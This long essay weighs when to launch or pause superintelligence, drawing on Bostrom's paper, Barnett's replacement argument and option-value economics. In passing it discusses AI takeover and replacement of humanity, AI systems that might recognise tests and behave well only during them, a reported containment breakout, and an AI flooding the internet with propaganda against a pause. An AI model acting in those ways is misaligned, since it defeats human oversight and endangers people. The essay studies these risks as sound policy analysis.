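The person-affecting view also leaves out more people than it may seem to. About 1.3 billion children will be born in the next ten years, but a decision as large as whether to launch a superintelligence would change who has children and when, and therefore which children are born. As Bostrom explains, hardly any future person would exist under both options, so on this view future people's interests give almost no reason to prefer either one.

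The 2003 paper already contained an early form of the 2026 paper's argument. If nobody alive could live to see humanity settle space, Bostrom wrote, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person, a disaster on the same scale as poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of them could live that long. A person-affecting utilitarian should then care about speed as well as safety, because living people would need advanced technology to arrive before they died of old age.

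### If AI systems took humanity's place

Barnett argues that the 2003 argument does not carry over to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle space, but an AI that killed everyone would probably still exist, and might build its own civilisation and spread through the galaxy. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the eight billion people alive now, but the universe would still be full of intelligent life. On this view, people should compare those eight billion deaths with the deaths that a delay would cause, without adding 10²³ future lives to one side.

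If he is right, the usual case for delay isn't really utilitarian. A utilitarian counts well-being wherever it occurs, and so should value a future full of happy AI systems as much as one full of equally happy humans. Every generation of humans also dies and leaves the world to others. Someone who thinks replacement by AI would destroy the value of the future must either doubt that AI systems would have good lives or care about the human species for its own sake.

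In a comment on Barnett's essay, Toby Tremlett says that replacement is far from certain. Somebody might use AI to make a biological weapon that killed everyone before AI systems could keep themselves running. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop working too.

Another commenter, Denkenberger, replies that the choice matters enormously unless the two futures are almost equally good. If an AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one, lowering the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point would save 0.1% of the future's value, which is still worth a delay of a million years. But if the AI civilisation would be worth 110% as much, the same reasoning implies that utilitarians should welcome the takeover.

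The calculation therefore depends on a guess about the minds of AI systems that nobody has built. These systems might not be conscious, and the result would then be what Bostrom has called "a Disneyland without children", with technological marvels and nobody to enjoy them. Barnett thinks this worry rests on the mistaken assumption that only biological brains can produce anything of moral value. An AI's willingness to kill eight billion people may be a better reason for pessimism, because it would show how the AI treats others who get in its way.

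Barnett also replies to Denkenberger that preventing a takeover now may only postpone humans' loss of control, and only for a very short time by astronomical standards. Denkenberger responds that even a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping control permanently would keep the stakes astronomical. With 10³⁰ future lives, that chance would be worth 10²¹ lives in expectation. But nobody can estimate such a tiny probability, and a badly run pause might just as easily reduce humanity's chance of keeping control by one in a billion.

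Barnett objects more broadly that nobody can predict what a policy will do over billions of years. People wouldn't accept a devastating war today on the basis of a calculation about the next billion years, so he asks why they should accept a delay to AI on that basis. Charlie Guthmann, another commenter, replies that Barnett can't claim ignorance about the harms and then assume the benefits.

A fair comparison has to count gains and losses over the same period. Bostrom's 97% break-even risk relies on benefits that last for 1,400 years. If an analyst counts only the next 30 years because later ones are too uncertain, the same model implies that people live an average of about 21 of those years without superintelligence and 30 with it, and the break-even risk falls to about 29%. If the analyst does count 1,400 years, the losses from extinction include the lives of people who would have been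 born in that time, unless there is a separate reason to leave them out. The person-affecting view provides such a reason, but uncertainty about the future does not.

Barnett's support for speed depends less on these arguments than on his estimate of the danger. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would hardly reduce the risk, because planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer mainly through widespread use. If he is right, delay makes little sense on either view. But the commenter titotal points out that if people learn to live with a technology as it spreads, a faster rollout gives them less time to learn.

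### Who among the living would gain from speed?

Suppose that a one-year delay would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.5%, and that a successful launch would stop people dying of disease and old age. The death rates below are rough figures for a rich country, except the last, which is invented.

| Person | Chance of dying during the year | Change in their chance of living to see a successful launch |
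|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 0.1% | Up 0.4 points |
| Aged 60 | 1% | Down 0.5 points |
| Aged 85 | 10% | Down 9.5 points |
| Seriously ill, at any age | 50% | Down 49 points |

On average, the delay would save about 41 million people and lose 62 million, so it would lead to more deaths overall. Yet most people would be better off with the delay, because half the world's population is younger than about 31 and few young people die in any one year. If everyone voted purely out of self-interest, the delay would probably win. The loss to one 85-year-old is as large as the combined gains to about 24 people aged 30.

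The officials and executives who decide whether to pause AI are seldom very old or very ill. Bostrom observes that such a group could keep postponing a launch indefinitely. Its members might sensibly prefer to wait for decades, and the healthy successors who had replaced them by then could prefer the same.

Bostrom expects poor people to benefit from speed too, because they have less to lose and more to gain. How much this matters depends on how much AI would lengthen life. Suppose the choice is between launching now and never launching, and life after a launch would have a quality of 1. If people have 40 years left without AI and would have 60 with it, someone whose life now has a quality of 0.9 should accept a risk of up to 40%, and someone at 0.3 should accept up to 80%. If they would have 1,400 years with AI, the limits rise to 97% and 99%, so their present quality of life hardly matters.

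Bostrom finds that people in poor countries have, on average, fewer years of life left than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

However, this argument assumes that the benefits would reach the poor. Treatments for tuberculosis and malaria exist, yet many poor people don't receive them. If only the rich received life-extending treatment, everybody else would share the risk of extinction for much less in return. A promise of access would do more to justify moving quickly on behalf of the poor than any estimate of how badly off they are now.

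### Has an 80-year-old already had a full life?

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Bostrom argues that their view favours an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor would generally gain from one. In the example above, if the 85-year-old's interests counted double, it would take about 47 people aged 30, instead of 24, to justify the delay.

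An 85-year-old has fewer years left than a 30-year-old but has already lived longer, so it isn't obvious that the 85-year-old is worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived should weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, with only one dose available. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim, despite having lived fewer years.

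Bostrom prefers to compare total lifespans, which would give the two equal claims. In rich countries, people now aged about 80 may have the shortest expected total lifespans without advanced AI, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. Since most people are well under 80, this measure still gives extra weight to the old and favours speed. He does not think the answer is clear for poor countries, where many more infants die.

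On what he calls the "full cup" view, by contrast, the best wait would be significantly longer. This view holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living much longer adds little, just as a full cup cannot hold any more water. A successful launch would therefore be less valuable, and the young would get priority because they haven't yet had their 70 years and could lose them if a launch went wrong.

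Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age because of the illness, pain and loneliness that often come with it. A superintelligence might restore people's health and keep their friends alive. Even without such improvements, many old people value their time highly. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up no more than one month of a year of life for excellent health.

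This is a good reply to the claim that late years are worth little. It doesn't answer the related "fair innings" view that everyone deserves a chance at a normal lifespan before anyone gets more. Someone could agree that an 80-year-old would enjoy another 50 years and still refuse to risk a child's first 70 years to provide them. Bostrom's example doesn't test this view, because both patients in it would die young.

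### What people want for their children and for humanity

The mathematician Olle Häggström is angry that Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only living people. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that this restriction lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions by calling them mere calculations, and that researchers are responsible for which calculations they choose to publish first. Bostrom had planned to analyse the impersonal view as well, but he writes in his preface that this work "might never get done".

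In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it could be one of several ethical theories weighed together in a decision, an approach called a "moral parliament". Examining one theory at a time is normal in philosophy, but a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery, or the tables of "acceptable" risk, will not know that the other theories still have to be considered.

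Häggström also objects that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that ordinary people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He cites no survey, and people accept small risks for much smaller benefits whenever they drive. Still, it is quite possible that many don't want to live for centuries, or would gamble with their own lives but not with everyone's. Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds a superintelligence.

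Bostrom considers what people want for their families. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, even if an early one would be better for her. But her grandchildren might prefer an earlier launch for her sake, so Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that Bostrom includes only relatives who are already alive, while he also cares about future generations. The wishes may also differ in strength. A grandmother who would accept a dangerous operation for herself might refuse to expose a healthy grandchild to the same danger.

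It is hard to say how much people care about humanity's survival. In 2019 the psychologist Stefan Schubert and colleagues found that most people did not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone. More people did when the researchers prompted them to think about the long-term consequences. Most people would be horrified by a virus that made everyone infertile, even if nobody died any sooner. That suggests they want humanity to continue, but it doesn't show how many deaths they would accept to ensure it.

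Someone can care about humanity's future without valuing it at 10³⁰ lives. The table shows how much a year's delay would have to lower the risk to be worthwhile if that future is valued at different numbers of lives, in addition to the 8.2 billion people alive now. It again assumes that AI would prevent every death.

| Extra value of humanity's future | Fall in risk that would justify a year's delay |
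|---|---|
| None | 0.76 points |
| Equal to 8.2 billion lives | 0.38 points |
| Equal to 82 billion lives | 0.07 points |
| 10³⁰ lives, with 10²¹ lost in each year of delay | 0.0000001 points |

Barnett's ten-year delay lowers the risk by an average of 0.1 points a year. Someone described by the second row should reject it, as Barnett does, while someone described by the third should accept it.

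## When is it worth waiting to learn more?

Barnett assumes that a ten-year delay lowers the risk by one percentage point. In practice, a company seldom knows how dangerous its system is, and finding out is one of the main reasons to wait. Economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1970s, at first in work on forests.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a government can turn a forest into farmland this year or next. It knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest's plants contain valuable medicines. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would compare the average of the forest's possible values with the value of the crops and choose the higher. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this comparison is biased towards the farm. If the government keeps the forest for a year, it can see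 what biologists discover and still clear the land afterwards, but if it clears the land now, any discoveries will come too late to change the decision. The economist Claude Henry developed the same idea that year.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, it arises when outcomes are uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible and useful information is expected. Waiting has no option value if nobody would learn anything from it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business investment. A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to see first whether demand will last, and Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the factory's cost.

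It can still be right to clear the forest at once. Fisher and Hanemann stress in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) that irreversibility only reduces the net benefit of acting now, and the crops may be valuable enough to make up for it.

The same reasoning applies to a finished AI system. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing it has an 80% chance of going well, worth +100, and a 20% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, worth -300. Releasing it immediately is then worth 80 minus 60, or 20 on average. Waiting a year subtracts 10, but the company can use the year for tests and abandon the system if it fails them.

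| What the company does | Expected benefit | Expected loss from disaster | Cost of waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now | 80 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Waits a year and learns nothing | 80 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Waits; tests catch one sixth of disastrous cases | 80 | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Waits; tests catch half | 80 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Waits; tests catch all | 80 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

Even fairly poor tests justify the year of waiting, because each disaster they prevent would do so much harm. But the table assumes that good systems always pass. If the tests catch half of the disastrous cases and wrongly fail a quarter of the good systems, the value of waiting falls from 40 back to 20.

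Waiting with the half-effective tests is worth 30 more than waiting without any tests, and 20 more than releasing now. Economists call both differences "option value". *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that Arrow and Fisher's version, 30 here, measures what learning adds for someone who is already waiting, while Dixit and Pindyck's, 20 here, measures the net gain from waiting. The company needs the second figure to decide whether to wait.

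The result also depends on the disaster being irreversible. If the company could withdraw a bad system after losing only 50, releasing now would be worth 70, and testing first would be worth no more than that, even if the tests were perfect.

Few researchers have measured option value, and their results vary. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what people would pay for the improvement.

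### Can people learn without deploying?

An oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, whereas a forest's plants can be tested for medicines without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann point out that if only development produces the information, the case for some development becomes stronger. How much development is needed depends on how quickly the answer emerges, and a few exploratory wells might be enough.

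Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn simply by waiting. In their main example, industries can switch from an old technology that improves by 2% a year to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster, and half of the industries using it would then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, which by their formula falls to about 13% after ten years and 8% after 20. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

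Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Faster progress lengthens the wait because a more capable technology would do more damage, and because more of its benefits lie far in the future, where a short delay hardly affects them. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

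The 40- and 60-year figures shouldn't be read as advice about AI. They assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so nobody gains by switching at first. If it started a little over 25% better, the formula would have the safest industries adopt it immediately, although full adoption would still take about 34 years at the lower growth rate. The model also requires growth to stay below its 4% discount rate, so it cannot represent the double-digit growth that some forecasters expect. The argument for starting with the least dangerous uses depends much less on these figures, and it resembles the reasoning behind staged release.

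Gans (2024) reaches different conclusions in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* by assuming that people learn differently. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises his argument that misinformation, disruption to education and job losses are hard to assess without releasing AI into the real world. If harms appear only when people use a technology, delaying it postpones learning about its harms as well as its benefits.

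In an invented example based on his model, a technology brings a benefit of 1 a year for two years, but if it is harmful it also does damage of 4 a year. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, they should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If a year of full use would reveal any harm, and they could then stop, they should adopt it if the chance is below 40%. At 30%, the first year loses 0.2 on average, but the second gains 0.7, because people continue only if the technology is safe.

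If they cannot stop, they should spread their bets. At a 20% chance of harm, they should adopt the technology in about two thirds of its possible uses in the first year, whereas without learning they would adopt it everywhere. At 27%, they should adopt it in just under half, whereas without learning they would avoid it altogether. Gans's general results are:

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
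|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
| By laboratory research | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists do not change |

Gans mostly considers harms like lost jobs and misinformation, and his argument is persuasive for those. Like RAND's argument for selling driverless cars early, it does not apply to a catastrophe that kills everyone. Even for ordinary harms, a small release may reveal enough. A few hundred testers could discover that a diagnostic model gives dangerous advice, though they could not show how it would affect employment.

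*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology by each date and changes as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly. In the paper's model, this policy gives the best guaranteed result when a regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace later.

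### A rule instead of a date

In the example with the half-effective tests, a company that waits a year gets 10 if it releases the system whatever the results, and 40 if it uses the results to decide whether to release it. Most timing models in this debate give a recommended date, but Bostrom also built one that gives a rule.

In that model, nobody knows how dangerous the first AGI will be. The chance that it would cause a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test the system each time their safety work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. The chance that it fails a test equals the risk at that moment, so a system with a 20% risk has an 80% chance of passing.

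The seven starting values average 50%. Leaving aside the safety work between tests, one failure raises that risk estimate to about 80%, while one pass lowers it to about 20% and a second pass lowers it only to about 12%. These tests are good at exposing terrible systems but are little help in distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems at either level usually pass.

The best rule is to launch early if the system keeps passing its tests and hold it back if it keeps failing. Unless the system was very dangerous to begin with, the launch typically comes within a year or two. The exact delays depend on Bostrom's guesses about the pace of safety work, but the advantage of a rule over a fixed launch date doesn't depend on them. The rule works only if dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones, and they might not if they could recognise a test and behave well during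 it. As Bostrom says, the people in charge must also be willing to act on the results.

### When a pause is hard to reverse

Human extinction and a permanent loss of control over AI would both be irreversible. Nobody has observed either, so the evidence is indirect. After OpenAI's models broke out of containment in July 2026, the company could still investigate and add safeguards. The incident is therefore good evidence that containment can fail, but much weaker evidence that a failure would be permanent.

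A pause can have irreversible effects too. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where countries cannot recover the money they spend on cutting emissions or undo the warming caused by waiting.

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could misfire. Some would waste the effort, such as rules that add paperwork without reducing danger, or a pause so early that people decide it was pointless. Others are political. People who warned of catastrophe might lose credibility when none followed, campaigners might turn violent, AI companies might unite against safety researchers, and countries might race harder once they saw how important the technology was. He also mentions recession and longer exposure to dangers that better AI could have reduced. The misfires that would be hardest to undo matter most for option value.

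The first is a temporary pause that becomes permanent. If, in the running example, the pause has a chance *h* of never ending, the company loses the 10 and gets nothing in that case. With half-effective tests, waiting is worth 50 × (1 − *h*) − 10, which is better than an immediate release as long as *h* is below 40%. If the tests catch only a quarter of disastrous cases, that limit drops to about 14%. A long pause can also make waiting worse than an immediate release, even if the pause eventually ends. If every extra year reduces the value of waiting by another 10 and the tests catch half of disastrous cases, waiting stops being worthwhile after three years.

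Bostrom thinks a pause could become permanent if officials found the risk of a launch unbearable every time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more about this happening under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion. Grace doubts that a stop would be permanent.

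History offers some support to both. In 1974 biologists suspended certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them after agreeing on safety rules the following year. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and it started again in 2017. But its 1973 ban on civilian supersonic flight over land lasted more than 50 years. In both research pauses, scientists had a specific task to finish before work could resume, which is a reason to write conditions for ending an AI pause into the original rule. AI companies and their investors would also press hard to end it. None of these cases is similar enough to AI to give us a probability, though 40% seems high for a short pause with such conditions.

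Releasing a system early can also lead to a permanent ban, so anyone who counts that risk against waiting should count it against early release. Germany decided to close its reactors after an accident in another country, and an AI disaster that people survived might provoke a similar reaction.

### Chips, rivals and enforcement

If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they could make a sudden leap when it ends. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, about as fast as the computing used to train AI has grown since the early 2010s. A laboratory would then have four times as much after a year. In his model, it could restart its research at twice the speed, or work at its original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety work.

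So the same chips could make the period after a pause more dangerous or less, depending on the rules for ending the pause. A gradually rising cap on research computing would prevent the worst of the leap. Growth in the number of chips might also slow, since companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy them, although they would still need some to serve customers. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until ordinary computers can run dangerous models and governments can no longer control them.

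Development could also move to countries or companies that take fewer precautions. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leading country alone paused for a few months, it would therefore lose part of its lead, which it might regain, but a pause of several years would probably lose the lead entirely. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programmes, where outsiders would see less of it.

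Powers to enforce a pause might outlast the reason for it. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* records the objection that a pause hands power to governments and committees, and the reply that committees with a serious task can do good work. Governments have controlled nuclear materials for decades without becoming totalitarian as a result. But Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents renewed it every year for more than four decades. Inspecting a limited number of large data centres would be much less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computer. Enforcement therefore becomes more worrying the longer a pause lasts, because ordinary computers may improve enough to need monitoring too.

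Bostrom's comparison of three kinds of pause shows how the risks vary:

| Kind of pause | What ends it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company uses up its lead | A competitor catches up | It ends before the safety work is complete |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government lifts it | Work moves abroad or into the military, or the rules outlive their purpose |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The countries agree to lift it | Members cheat, or tight enforcement makes the ban permanent |

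He finds the first kind relatively attractive because it is self-limiting. He also expects a government moratorium to be easier to lift if officials introduced it for technical reasons than if it came from a mass movement against AI.

### Will it still be possible to pause later?

People who would rather pause later also appeal to option value. They want to continue for now, learn from better models and stop when the danger is clearer. This works only if they can still stop by then.

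Grace (2026), in *AI pause the case for ASAP*, doubts that anyone can stop AI development at exactly the right moment. She argues that a pause now would make another one easier, because governments would have built the machinery and the public would have seen that a pause was possible. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, expects pausing to get harder. One possible reason, suggested by a commenter on Grace's post, is that a sufficiently capable AI could flood the internet with persuasive articles against a pause.

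Another commenter points to Covid restrictions, which created organised opposition that might make people less willing to accept restrictions in the next pandemic. An AI pause would disturb daily life far less than a lockdown, so the backlash would probably be smaller. But a pause that seemed unnecessary could still discredit the idea of pausing, and a third commenter gives about 50-50 odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

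The American government's request to limit GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 showed that it could quickly delay a release, but not whether it could stop training. One commenter thinks the government could halt the large American laboratories almost at once, but expects an agreement with China to take longer. A country that plans to pause later could negotiate inspections and practise a shutdown now, with little delay to AI's benefits.
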